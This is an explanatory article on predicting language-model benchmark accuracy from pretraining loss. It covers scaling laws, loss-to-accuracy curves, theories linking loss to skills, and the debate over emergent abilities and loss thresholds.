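# Predicting what language models can do from their pretraining loss: the two-stage method, its evidence and its use for safety

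## Pretraining loss, benchmark accuracy and the two-stage forecast

A large language model takes the start of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. It writes answers, essays and code by repeating this step. Training a very large model costs so much that a developer can usually do it only once, so developers want to know beforehand how good the model will be. In two-stage prediction, a forecaster first uses the planned size of the training run to estimate the finished model's loss, a measure of how well it predicts text, and then converts that loss into an expected score on a test.

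### Tokens, loss and perplexity

The pieces of text are called tokens. A tokenizer cuts text up by a fixed procedure, leaving common words whole and breaking rarer ones into fragments. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) ran 96 gigabytes of web pages through a tokenizer with a vocabulary of 50,257 different tokens. The 16.2 billion words became 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 per word.

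In pretraining, the first phase of training, the model processes a large body of text and assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens at each position. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output, often billions of them) to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts each next token in a text, and a lower loss means better prediction. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and the loss for that token is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. A probability of 0.10 gives a loss of −ln 0.10, or about 2.30, while 0.50 gives about 0.69 and certainty gives zero. The pretraining loss is the average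 over every token in the text. It is also called cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity.

Strictly speaking, perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the two measures always rank models in the same order. A loss of 2.30 corresponds to a perplexity of 10, which is what a model would have if it chose at random among ten equally likely tokens at every step.

Loss per token has an awkward property, which is that it depends on the tokenizer. Longer tokens are harder to guess, but there are fewer of them to guess. To compare models with different tokenizers, researchers therefore divide by the length of the text in bytes, the units in which computers store characters. *The Pile* (2021), which introduced a large collection of training text, gives the conversion:

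BPB = (T/B) × ℓ / ln 2

Here BPB is bits per byte, ℓ is the loss per token, T and B are the lengths of the text in tokens and in bytes, and dividing by ln 2 converts natural logarithms to bits. On the Pile, the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-2 produces 0.29335 tokens per byte, so a loss of 2.30 per token is about 0.97 bits per byte. A model whose tokenizer used longer tokens, at 0.22 per byte, would have a loss of 3.07 per token at the same 0.97 bits per byte. Comparing the two per-token losses would wrongly suggest that this model was much worse.

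Bits per byte depends on the tokenizer, although papers often call it independent. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) points out that the tokenizer affects both the number of tokens per byte and the model's loss in bits per token. For example, an untrained model that spreads its probability evenly over 50,257 tokens starts at about 4.6 bits per byte on the Pile, while one that spreads it evenly over the 256 possible bytes starts at 8.

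### Base models and benchmark scores

Pretraining produces a base model, which may continue text very well but is not yet the assistant that the public uses. To make it one, developers post-train it by fine-tuning it on examples of good answers and applying reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. According to Raschka, pretraining gives the model knowledge and post-training lets it access that knowledge. In a two-stage forecast, the loss is the base model's, and the test score usually is too.

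A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and accuracy is the share a model gets right. MMLU, for example, consists of examination questions in subjects such as law, mathematics and US history. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25% on average, which is called the chance level. On a test of mathematical word problems with free-form answers, the chance level is near zero. An accuracy of 30% is therefore only slightly better than guessing on MMLU, but much better than guessing on the word problems.

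A multiple-choice question can be scored by showing a model all the options and taking the letter to which the model assigns the highest probability. Small models do badly at this even where they have some of the relevant knowledge, so forecasters often use ranked classification instead. For example, an item from HellaSwag, a benchmark about how everyday scenes continue, describes a woman outside with a bucket and a dog that is trying to avoid a bath. The researcher attaches each candidate ending to the description in turn, computes the loss on the words of that ending, and counts the ending with the lowest loss as the model's answer. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, chose ranked classification because it shows progress across a wide range of model sizes, whereas the ability to pick the right letter appears only at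 several billion parameters.

### From training scale to loss

For some years, people usually judged how able a model was likely to be by its parameter count. This worked tolerably while most developers trained on similar amounts of text, around 300 billion tokens. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) then introduced Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens, across a large range of benchmarks. Two models of equal size can therefore differ widely in ability if one has trained on much more text, but a forecast from parameter count alone would give them the same score.

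Loss takes in both quantities. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the following formula to more than 400 training runs:

L(N,D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because the preceding words never fully determine the next one. A/N^α is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the loss added by training on a limited number of tokens. The constants A and B set how large these terms are, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. All five constants come from fitting the curve to finished training runs, and they change with the tokenizer and the text.

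Scaling up brings diminishing returns. With an exponent of 0.23, doubling the number of parameters, N, multiplies the first penalty by 2^−0.23, a reduction of only about 15%. If N is fixed, training on more text reduces the second penalty but not the first.

A companion formula estimates the computation that a run needs:

C ≈ 6ND

C counts floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications. Kaplan and colleagues explain the factor of 6 by counting the operations per token. To process one token, the model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. Working backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, or 4N. The total is 6N operations per token, or 6ND for D tokens. This gives about 5.0 × 10^23 operations for Gopher and 5.9 × 10^23 for Chinchilla, close enough that Hoffmann and colleagues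 treat the two amounts as equal. So the amount of computation does not determine ability either, and a forecaster has to consider N and D separately.

This matters more now than it did in 2022. About 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers train small models far past that ratio because a small model takes little compute to run.

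The first stage's formula describes existing runs well but has a weaker record on runs much larger than those used to fit it. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) went back to the original Chinchilla data and found that the predictions got worse as the gap in computation grew. The small runs also have to be well tuned. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted the law to models of 4 to 34 million parameters, varying how many combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate, they tried at each size. With 4 combinations no law was visible, with 16 they could not estimate it reliably, and with 64 it showed clearly but extrapolated poorly. They got an accurate law only with 256. Too little tuning can therefore ruin the forecast in the first stage, before loss is used to predict accuracy.

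### Three losses that can stand in the middle

Papers on two-stage prediction all speak of "loss", but they do not all mean the same one.

The easiest loss to obtain is the loss on the training distribution, the same mixture of text the model is learning from, because training already produces it. As long as no text is repeated, it is also a fair estimate of the loss on fresh text of the same kind, and Hoffmann and colleagues used it that way. It is not useful for comparing models trained on different material. A model trained on repetitive computer code will show a lower loss than one trained on poetry because code is easier to predict. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) point out in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* that losses over different distributions are not comparable, so such models need to be tested on a common text.

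The second option is to measure the loss on a separate validation text, which the developer keeps out of training and uses for every model. This text can be public or private. *Byte Language Models* (2026) uses a public collection of 18,523 documents that the makers of the open model OLMo 3 had set aside, drawn from web pages, books, Wikipedia, scientific papers and other sources. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) discusses figures for 13 OpenAI models on a held-out sample of the company's own code. Some early evidence suggests that the exact text need not matter much when the training data stay the same. Kaplan and colleagues tested their models on several other datasets and found that the loss on each fell along with the loss on the training distribution, with a roughly constant gap between the two.

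Task loss, the third, is computed only on the benchmark. Bhagia and colleagues define it as the negative log-probability of the correct answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes. In the HellaSwag item, this is the loss on only the words in which the dog gets wet and runs away. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, give two reasons why task loss can diverge from pretraining loss: pretraining loss is an average over documents that vary in difficulty, and a test question may be unlike anything in the training text. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) likewise argues for task-specific measures, because pretraining loss can stop being informative about a task while ability at that task is still changing.

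Task loss has drawbacks too. Researchers have to compute it separately for each benchmark, and they can't compute it for one that does not exist yet. It also doesn't measure how likely the model finds the wrong answers, although in ranked classification a model scores only when it ranks the right answer above all of them.

### From loss to accuracy

For the second stage, forecasters usually fit an S-shaped curve, the sigmoid or logistic function:

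Acc(L) = b + a/(1 + exp(k(L − L0)))

Acc is accuracy, and b is the floor, normally the chance level. The constant a is the distance from the floor to the ceiling, L0 is the loss at which accuracy is halfway between them, and k sets how steep the curve is. The curve has this shape because weak models have a high loss and guess, while strong models have a low loss and get nearly everything right, so accuracy must rise from one level to the other as loss falls. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) identifies two assumptions in this use of validation loss, which can fail independently: that the average loss is enough to predict the score on every task, and that the path between chance and saturation is logistic.

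An invented benchmark has four options per question, so b = 0.25 and a = 0.75, with k = 10 and L0 = 0.90 bits per byte. For a model with a loss of 1.20, the exponent is 10 × (1.20 − 0.90) = 3. Since exp(3) is about 20.1, accuracy is 0.25 + 0.75/21.1, or 28.6%. The last column of the table gives the change in forecast accuracy if the predicted loss is off by 0.02.

| Loss (bits per byte) | k(L − L0) | Forecast accuracy | Effect of a 0.02 error in loss |
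|---|---|---|---|
| 1.20 | 3 | 28.6% | about 0.7 points |
| 0.90 | 0 | 62.5% | about 3.75 points |
| 0.80 | −1 | 79.8% | about 2.9 points |

The slope at the midpoint is a × k/4, here 1.875, and multiplying it by 0.02 gives the 3.75 points. This slope varies a lot between real benchmarks. In the curves that Bhagia and colleagues fitted, k is 4.83 for MMLU and 12.74 for HellaSwag, so the same 0.02 error at the midpoint would change predicted accuracy by about 1.8 points on MMLU and more than 4.5 on HellaSwag.

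The flat part of the curve causes a different kind of trouble. At a loss of 1.20 the invented model stands 3.6 points above chance. On a benchmark of 500 questions the sampling error alone is about 2 points, so a forecaster who has only small models, all of them out on this stretch, can hardly tell where the climb will begin or how steep it will be. (On some tests, Du and colleagues found, models stay at chance until their loss drops below a particular threshold.)

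Accuracy can also be predicted directly, by fitting it to training scale in one step. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), which proposes a direct law, points out that the two-stage method needs loss to track accuracy closely, because any error in that relationship carries into the final forecast. However, the two-stage method gets more data from each training run. A run has one final N and D, but every checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) supplies another pair of loss and accuracy. Bhagia and colleagues, who forecast the accuracy of two OLMo 2 models from a "ladder" of 16 small runs, had about 1,400 such pairs for their second stage. When a two-stage forecast misses, one can also check whether the error came from the predicted loss or from the conversion to accuracy.

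Forecasting a model's abilities before training helps with safety because it gives the developer time to arrange security and testing, or to decide against the run. A developer who learns only after training that a model can help with a cyberattack already has a dangerous model to guard. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes that AI companies compare their models' perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. Whether loss can forecast dangerous abilities in addition to exam scores is therefore a practical question.

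## What theory says about loss and task performance

Since loss is the negative logarithm of a probability, a model's loss on a particular answer gives its probability of producing that answer, as Du and colleagues point out:

p(answer | question) = exp(−ℓ(answer | question))

Here ℓ is the sum of the losses on the answer's tokens. If an answer has two tokens, with losses of 0.5 and 1.5, the total is 2 and the model produces the answer with probability exp(−2), or 13.5%. (The unit of a loss in natural logarithms is the nat, so this is a loss of 2 nats.)

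Pretraining loss is an average over a whole corpus, and the tokens that matter for a given test may be a tiny part of it. Suppose a skill matters for one token in 10,000. If training cuts the loss on those tokens from 4 nats to 2, the probability the model gives the correct token rises from 1.8% to 13.5%, but the average loss falls by only 0.0002 nats. An error of 0.01 nats in a forecast of the average would be fifty times larger than that fall. The average could also fall by 0.0002 nats because the model predicts commas slightly better, with no change in the skill.

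The average loss therefore doesn't determine the probability of any particular answer. If it predicts test scores, the loss on rare, important tokens must be linked to the loss on other tokens. Theorists have proposed several such links.

### A ceiling on classification errors

Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020), in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, studied text classification tasks, such as telling favorable film reviews from unfavorable ones. A language model can do this by completing a sentence such as "This movie is", added to the end of a review. Its probabilities for "good" and "boring" as the next word indicate whether the review is favorable. The researchers call a task natural if a weighted sum of the true next-word probabilities solves it well. To test whether real tasks are natural, they gave a simple classifier the probabilities that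 a small GPT-2 model assigned to 30 or fewer relevant words. The classifier sorted film reviews with 82.6% accuracy, compared with 91.4% when they fine-tuned the whole model.

For natural tasks they prove the following bound:

classification loss ≤ τ + √(2B²ε/γ)

τ is the classification loss that would remain with perfect next-word probabilities, and B is a limit on the weight of any single word. ε is the gap between the model's pretraining loss and the lowest achievable loss. γ is, roughly, the share of the corpus that consists of text like the task's.

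The proof uses Pinsker's inequality, which limits how much two probability distributions can differ when the excess loss is small. A model with a small ε has next-word probabilities close to the true ones, so the weighted sum and the classification come out nearly the same. Dividing by γ allows for the worst case, in which all the excess loss falls on the task's kind of text. If that text makes up 0.001 of the corpus, the excess loss on it could be 1,000ε.

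This worst case greatly weakens the bound. With B = 1 and ε = 0.1 nats, the square-root term is 0.45 if the whole corpus resembles the task, but 14.1 if only 0.001 of it does. A classifier that always outputs zero has a hinge loss of 1, which is one of the measures the proof allows, so a ceiling of 14.1 is uninformative. Saunshi and colleagues expect real errors to be more evenly spread, and they prove a tighter bound for that case. Even the tighter bound is only a ceiling, so forecasters can't use it to predict how far below it a model will land. It also covers only classification, not written solutions or code.

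### Many small jumps under a smooth curve

Loss and task performance would be tied much more closely if models learned skills in a fixed order. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) suppose that predicting text takes a very large number of separate skills and pieces of knowledge, called quanta, each of which a model either has or lacks. They also suppose that models learn the most frequently useful quanta first, and that these frequencies follow a power law, with the k-th quantum helping on a share of tokens proportional to k^−(α+1).

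The smooth loss curve then follows from simple addition. Let each quantum reduce the loss from b to a on the tokens that use it. A model that has learned the first n quanta still pays the extra b − a on every token that needs a later one. Adding up the frequencies of all the later quanta gives a total proportional to n^−α, so:

L_n − a ∝ n^−α

If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to N and the loss falls as N^−α, the same form as the parameter term in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula. Michaud and colleagues assume that a model needs a certain number of examples to learn each quantum, which gives a smaller exponent for data, α/(α+1).

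In this theory, even a model's rare skills can be inferred from its average loss. Learning a skill that matters for one token in 10,000 barely lowers the loss, but every model learns it at the same loss, after all the more common skills. The loss therefore determines n, and hence which skills the model has.

Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on artificial data. They trained small networks on 500 puzzles. In each puzzle, the network had to determine whether three particular positions in a string of 100 bits held an odd or even number of ones. Some puzzles appeared far more often than others, with frequencies that followed a power law. The loss on each puzzle fell abruptly, while the average loss across puzzles fell smoothly. This shows that the mechanism can work on data built to suit it.

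The evidence from language is more mixed. They measured the loss of the open Pythia models on about 10 million tokens of the Pile. For some tokens the loss dropped suddenly at one model size, but for most it improved at several sizes, which fits the theory only if those tokens draw on many quanta. They also grouped tokens by which of the model's parameters affected the prediction, hoping that each group would correspond to a skill. The group sizes fell off with a slope of −1.24, compared with the predicted −1.08. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the match is encouraging but loose.

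Michaud and colleagues say discreteness is probably their riskiest assumption, and they concede that some skills may depend on others. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024), which extends their model, suggests that networks learn quanta gradually and in parallel, which would make the jumps less sharp. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) found that the model predicts the exponent for parameters well but usually underestimates the one for training steps. A smooth power law also does not show that skills are discrete. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) predict the exponent for data from how quickly the correlation between two tokens in the text fades with distance and how much a longer context reduces uncertainty about the next token. Their predictions closely match training runs on two text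 collections.

If the quanta theory is right, one could forecast when a model will learn an ability from how often that ability would help predict the training text. Given the exponent of 0.083 measured on Pythia, learning a skill half as common as another would take twice as much data and a model about 1.9 times as large. However, these frequencies are hard to measure. The grouping method took so much computation that Michaud and colleagues ran it only on the smallest Pythia model.

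### Combinations of skills

Most real tasks need several skills at once. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) uses an old example in which city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence. To tell who "they" are, a reader has to resolve a pronoun, reason about cause and effect, and know something about councils and protests. A model split evenly between the two answers has a loss of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, on that question. A human reader is certain of the answer, so all of this is excess loss, which is loss above the minimum set by the unpredictability of language.

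They also use excess loss to explain why small improvements in pretraining loss can matter so much. If the minimum loss is 1.6 nats, a fall from 2.0 to 1.8 cuts the total by only 10% but the excess by half. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, using ten times the parameters and ten times the data also cuts the excess roughly in half.

The theory assumes that a model's loss on multiple-choice questions about a passage closely tracks its excess loss on ordinary text, and that each passage requires a random set of k skills. Because the skills are mixed at random, a limited number of mistakes cannot cause high failure rates on most skills, whichever passages the mistakes fall on. For example, suppose a model errs on 10% of passages and each passage needs 8 skills. The theory's basic theorem then guarantees that at least 80% of skills fail in no more than about 31% of the passages that use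 them. With 16 skills per passage, the figure falls to about 24%.

Joining passages in pairs at most doubles the error per piece, so once the excess loss has halved, the guarantee for pairs of skills is as good as the earlier guarantee for single skills. Another tenfold increase in scale extends it to groups of four, and one more to groups of eight. With 10,000 skills there are about 10^32 possible groups of eight, far more than 10 trillion tokens of text could contain. A model might therefore be able to do a dangerous task whose component skills are common, even if its training text has no example of the whole task.

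Arora and Goyal guarantee only that most skills and combinations of skills improve, so a forecaster can't apply the result to a particular one. They prove that some questions satisfy their first assumption, but those questions are artificial, and whether real benchmark questions also satisfy it has to be tested. The theory also can't predict how fast the loss falls on a particular kind of text, such as mathematics or code, which is a serious gap for anyone forecasting hacking ability from the average loss across the whole corpus.

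### Coverage, and success over many attempts

Developers rarely use a base model's first answer as it comes. They may sample many answers and keep the best one, or apply reinforcement learning, which can only reward successes that the model actually produces. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, argue that cross-entropy can be a poor guide to how well this will go. They propose a different quantity, the coverage profile:

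Cov_N = P[p_data(y | x) / p_model(y | x) ≥ N]

The probability is over prompts x and responses y drawn from the data distribution. Cov_N is the share of those responses to which the model gives at most 1/N of the probability they have in the data. Such responses are unlikely to turn up in N attempts, so a lower Cov_N is better.

Take two invented models and ten questions, each with one right answer, which the data distribution always gives.

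| | Probability of the right answer | Average answer loss (nats) | Cov_100 | Success in one attempt | Success within 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% on all ten questions | 2.30 | 0 | 10% | over 99.9% |
| Model B | 90% on nine, one in a million on the tenth | 1.48 | 0.1 | 81% | 90% |

Model B has the lower loss and is far better on the first attempt. But it will almost never find the right answer to the tenth question, so reinforcement learning would have no correct answers to reinforce. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) found in practice that models rewarded only for complete success failed to learn the desired behavior when they lacked coverage of it.

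Chen and colleagues saw a similar reversal in models trained on a reasoning task about graphs. Excess loss improved steadily during training, but coverage sometimes got worse. Coverage predicted success better than excess loss did for large N, and about equally well for small N. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) reports a related pattern in models that control robots, where later checkpoints had higher average success but succeeded less often when allowed many attempts. Loss can also be misleading about single answers. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) show in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* that the more accurate of two models does not always have lower perplexity, because a more confident model is penalized more for its mistakes.

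Low loss guarantees some coverage. Chen and colleagues prove that Cov_N is at most the excess loss over the whole response divided by ln(N/e). But excess loss adds up over a long response, so 0.01 nats per token becomes 10 nats over 1,000 tokens. By this estimate, reducing the failure rate to 10% would then take about e^100 attempts, so the bound is useless for forecasting in such cases.

Their main theorem explains why pretraining works better than that. On every training example that a model leaves uncovered, its loss is at least ln N nats higher than the true distribution's, so the model that best fits the training data cannot leave many uncovered. The resulting bound on Cov_N does not depend explicitly on response length. In an extreme case, a simple model may give zero probability to an event so rare that it never appears in the training data. The expected loss is then infinite, even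 though the model fails to cover only that one event.

Coverage also has problems as a forecasting tool. Nobody can compute it directly because the true data distribution is unknown, so *TailSFT* (2026) substitutes pass@K, the share of questions that a model answers correctly at least once in K attempts, with K large. The theory requires training data that contain good answers. Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for picking the best of N answers, but they leave open what reinforcement learning requires. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) proves that REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method, can lose good initial coverage during training and then need exponentially many steps to recover it.

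### What an experiment should find

The theories can be compared on one experiment, in which researchers train models of several sizes on the same text, save checkpoints, and plot each checkpoint's test accuracy against its pretraining loss.

If models learn quanta in a fixed order, checkpoints of every size should fall on the same curve of task performance against loss. Scores on a test that depends on a single quantum, or on several of similar frequency, should jump at a particular loss, and the thresholds that Du and colleagues report could be jumps of this kind. Scores on a test that draws on quanta of very different frequencies should rise gradually. Changing the data mix would change the frequencies and therefore the order of learning, so models trained on different text should follow different curves.

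Arora and Goyal's theory suggests that performance improves gradually as loss falls, with combinations of skills lagging behind single skills. To guarantee the same performance on paired skills as on single skills, a model's excess loss should have to be about half as large. The theory also implies that, at equal loss, a model trained on text that demands more skills per passage should have a better guarantee.

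Saunshi and colleagues give an upper bound on task error that falls as the loss approaches its minimum. Checkpoints with the same loss can have different errors below that bound. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) finds that models already at the minimum loss can still differ in performance after fine-tuning. Du and colleagues reply that large language models are generally far from this minimum.

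Coverage theory predicts that models with the same loss will differ in task performance, mainly when they get many attempts or go through reinforcement learning. The theory could still hold if first-attempt accuracy followed the same curve against loss for every model, because two models can have the same most likely answers and still assign very different probabilities to rare correct ones. A better test would compare the success of models with the same loss over hundreds of attempts.

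## Models compared at the same loss, and abilities that appear below a threshold

Du and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind with 31 models, all with the same corpus, tokenizer and architecture. The corpus was four parts English to one part Chinese, and most of the English came from web pages. The three largest models had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters. The first two were trained on 3 trillion tokens each and the third on 2.5 trillion. The researchers saved a checkpoint of these models about every 43 billion tokens and tested the checkpoints on six English benchmarks and six Chinese counterparts. The other 28 models were smaller and had shorter training runs.

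### One curve for models of different sizes

The table gives the correlation between loss and score across the checkpoints of the three large models. A rank correlation (Spearman's) of −1 means that a lower loss always went with a higher score, and a linear correlation (Pearson's) of −1 means that the points also lay on a straight line.

| Kind of test | English benchmark (rank, linear) | Chinese benchmark (rank, linear) |
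|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | TriviaQA (−0.996, −0.994) | NLPCC-KBQA (−0.984, −0.982) |
| Everyday continuations | HellaSwag (−0.996, −0.994) | ClozeT (−0.986, −0.985) |
| Reading comprehension | RACE (−0.977, −0.963) | C3 (−0.988, −0.993) |
| Resolving pronouns | WinoGrande (−0.978, −0.988) | CLUEWSC (−0.947, −0.972) |
| Examinations | MMLU (−0.804, −0.903) | C-Eval (−0.831, −0.884) |
| Math word problems | GSM8K (−0.975, −0.874) | GSM8K-Chinese (−0.948, −0.829) |

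High correlations are weak evidence by themselves. Loss falls and scores rise as training goes on, so for any one model the number of training steps would correlate strongly with the scores too. Stronger evidence is that on each test, checkpoints of the three different-sized models got about the same score when they had the same loss. When Du and colleagues plotted the scores against training compute, the models followed separate curves on most tests.

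A checkpoint from the middle of a run differs from a model whose training was meant to end there, because developers usually lower the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) over the course of a run. Du and colleagues therefore trained the 28 smaller models, which had 300 million to 6 billion parameters, from scratch on 33 to 500 billion tokens, and gave each a learning-rate schedule that fitted the length of its run. The results for these finished models also largely fell on common curves.

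To check their findings on outside models, Du and colleagues read losses and scores off the published figures for Meta's LLaMA models, which have 7 to 65 billion parameters. On six tests of question answering and common sense, most points followed one trend. The exception was the 65-billion-parameter model in the first 10% of its training, when its loss was above 1.8 and it did worse than smaller models at the same loss. Du and colleagues suggest that Meta may have smoothed the published curves, which would distort the early points most, but they had no checkpoints to test this. The Pythia models, whose checkpoints are public, showed no such exception on six tests.

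Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022), in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, had already found the same pattern over a wider range of sizes. They studied Meta's OPT models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and averaged accuracy over 74 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests. When they plotted accuracy against perplexity on a validation text, the curves for different sizes largely overlapped. Smaller models (except the very smallest) did better for a given amount of compute, and larger models did better for a given number of training tokens. Models of every size were also improving on much the same tokens at a given perplexity, which fits the idea that they learn skills in a fixed order.

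However, scores on single tasks fluctuated much more during training than the average over 74 tasks did, although they still roughly followed perplexity. Xia and colleagues also generated texts to which small models assigned higher probability than large models did, and perplexity on those texts followed validation perplexity less closely. Two models with the same loss therefore behave similarly but not identically.

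The pattern seems to hold even after fine-tuning. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, fine-tuned checkpoints of the OpenLLaMA models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters on examples from a benchmark. Checkpoints that started with the same pretraining loss ended with similar scores, whatever their size. All these comparisons are within one family of models, and models trained on different text can score differently at the same loss.

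### Four tests with a threshold near 2.2

On eight of the 12 tests, Du and colleagues saw scores improve steadily from the start. On the other four (MMLU, C-Eval, GSM8K and the Chinese translation of GSM8K), the scores of all three large models stayed at chance until loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to climb. Higher loss is worse, so a model "above" this threshold is weaker than one below it. These four tests have the weakest linear correlations in the table because, while a model is guessing, its score goes up and down by luck as its loss falls.

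The four tests share a threshold, which is surprising because they have little in common. MMLU and C-Eval are multiple-choice exams in different languages, while GSM8K requires a worked solution to a math problem. However, evidence for the exact value is limited, because the 28 smaller models all stayed close to chance on these tests and the thresholds therefore come from only three training runs.

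Scores on RACE rose from the start, even though RACE, like MMLU, consists of multiple-choice examination questions with solved examples in the prompt. This is evidence against the idea that MMLU has a threshold because weak models can't yet answer by letter. Du and colleagues think the two tests differ because MMLU is harder. A RACE question comes with an article that contains the answer, while MMLU requires knowledge of many fields.

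Du and colleagues call an ability emergent if models with higher pretraining loss lack it and models with lower pretraining loss have it. According to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), the more common definition comes from Wei and others (2022). That definition uses model size instead of loss and also requires that people could not have predicted the ability by extrapolating from small models. Size is an awkward measure because a smaller model can outperform a larger one, as Chinchilla outperformed Gopher.

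In the loss-based definition, performance on an emergent ability is:

P(L) = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

L is the pretraining loss, η is the threshold, and a performance of 0 means chance level. f can be any function that rises as the loss falls, so the definition includes gradual improvement that starts at η as well as a sudden jump.

The loss threshold implies a threshold in model size. If the amount of training text is fixed, the loss depends on the number of parameters N as follows:

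L(N) = L∞ + (N0/N)^α

L∞ is the loss that an infinitely large model would reach on that amount of text, and N0 is the size at which a model's loss is exactly 1 nat higher. The ability appears when L(N) < η, which means that (N0/N)^α < η − L∞. Raising both sides to the power 1/α and solving for N gives:

N > N0·(η − L∞)^(−1/α)

With invented values of L∞ = 1.7, N0 = 100 million, α = 0.3 and η = 2.2, the gap η − L∞ is 0.5. Since 0.5^(−1/0.3) is about 10, the ability appears at about 10 times N0, or 1 billion parameters. If the threshold were 2.1 instead, the ability would appear at about 2.1 billion parameters, so an error of 0.1 nats in the threshold roughly doubles the forecast size.

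If η were below 1.7, no model trained on that amount of text would gain the ability, however large the model. Training on more text could bring the loss below η, because L∞ corresponds to E + B/D^β in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula and falls as D grows. An ability therefore has no fixed size threshold, since a smaller model can gain it with more training text.

### Does the scoring create the jump?

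Some abilities appear to jump sharply as models grow. Berti and colleagues cite three-digit addition, where a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that such jumps come from the researchers' choice of metric.

A five-token answer that counts only if every token is right illustrates their argument. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^5. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 and then to 0.9, the score goes from 3% to 17% to 59%. Both steps raise p by 0.2, but the first adds 14 percentage points to the score and the second adds 42.

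To test this, Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must change to correct an answer. They reported that the improvement then looked smooth. With more test questions, they found that small models that had seemed to score zero were getting a few answers right.

Berti and colleagues object that measuring error in tokens can make a badly wrong answer look nearly right. For example, the sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724, and an answer of 2724 can be off by only one token but wrong by 7,000. They also object to how Schaeffer and colleagues searched BIG-Bench for emergent abilities. Schaeffer and colleagues counted a task as emergent only if the gap between the best and worst scores was more than 100 times the median gap between successive models. Four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would have a ratio of 8.5, so even that jump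 would not count.

The complaint about edit distance is fair if one wants to know whether a model can add. But a smooth measure is useful for forecasting even if it measures arithmetic poorly, because a forecaster can extrapolate it and then work out the exact-match score. Using this method on tests with a threshold depends on whether such a measure exists for them.

Answers on MMLU and C-Eval are single letters, so errors can't multiply over several tokens, but each question is still scored as right or wrong. Du and colleagues therefore measured the probability that the model gave to the correct option. This probability stayed at chance level until the loss reached about the same threshold, and then rose.

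They also tried the Brier score, one of the metrics that Schaeffer and colleagues had used. For one question it is:

Σ (y − ŷ)²

The sum runs over the answer options. For each option, y is 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise, and ŷ is the probability the model gives it. The benchmark's score is the average of this sum over all questions, and lower is better. On this measure the models improved before the threshold, which seems to support Schaeffer and colleagues.

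But a model can improve its Brier score without answering any more questions correctly. Suppose the correct answers are spread evenly over four options. A model that always puts all its probability on A scores 0 on a quarter of the questions and 2 on the rest, for an average of 1.5. If it learns to give every option 0.25, its score halves to 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75, but its answers are still no better than chance. Du and colleagues' models did not get below 0.75 until their loss had reached the threshold.

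Du and colleagues used the same reasoning to reinterpret Schaeffer and colleagues' results on four BIG-Bench tasks. They suspect that Schaeffer and colleagues divided their published Brier scores by the number of options. If so, random guessing would score 0.25 with two options, 0.1875 with four and 0.16 with five, and only the largest model did better than that.

Xia and colleagues' data give some support to both sides. On six tasks known for sudden improvement, accuracy rose steeply once perplexity fell below 8, or a loss of about 2.1. Yet scores on such tasks grew smoothly from checkpoint to checkpoint, which they took as support for Schaeffer and colleagues. Du and colleagues reply that the smooth measure, the perplexity of the right answer, can improve while the wrong answers also become more probable.

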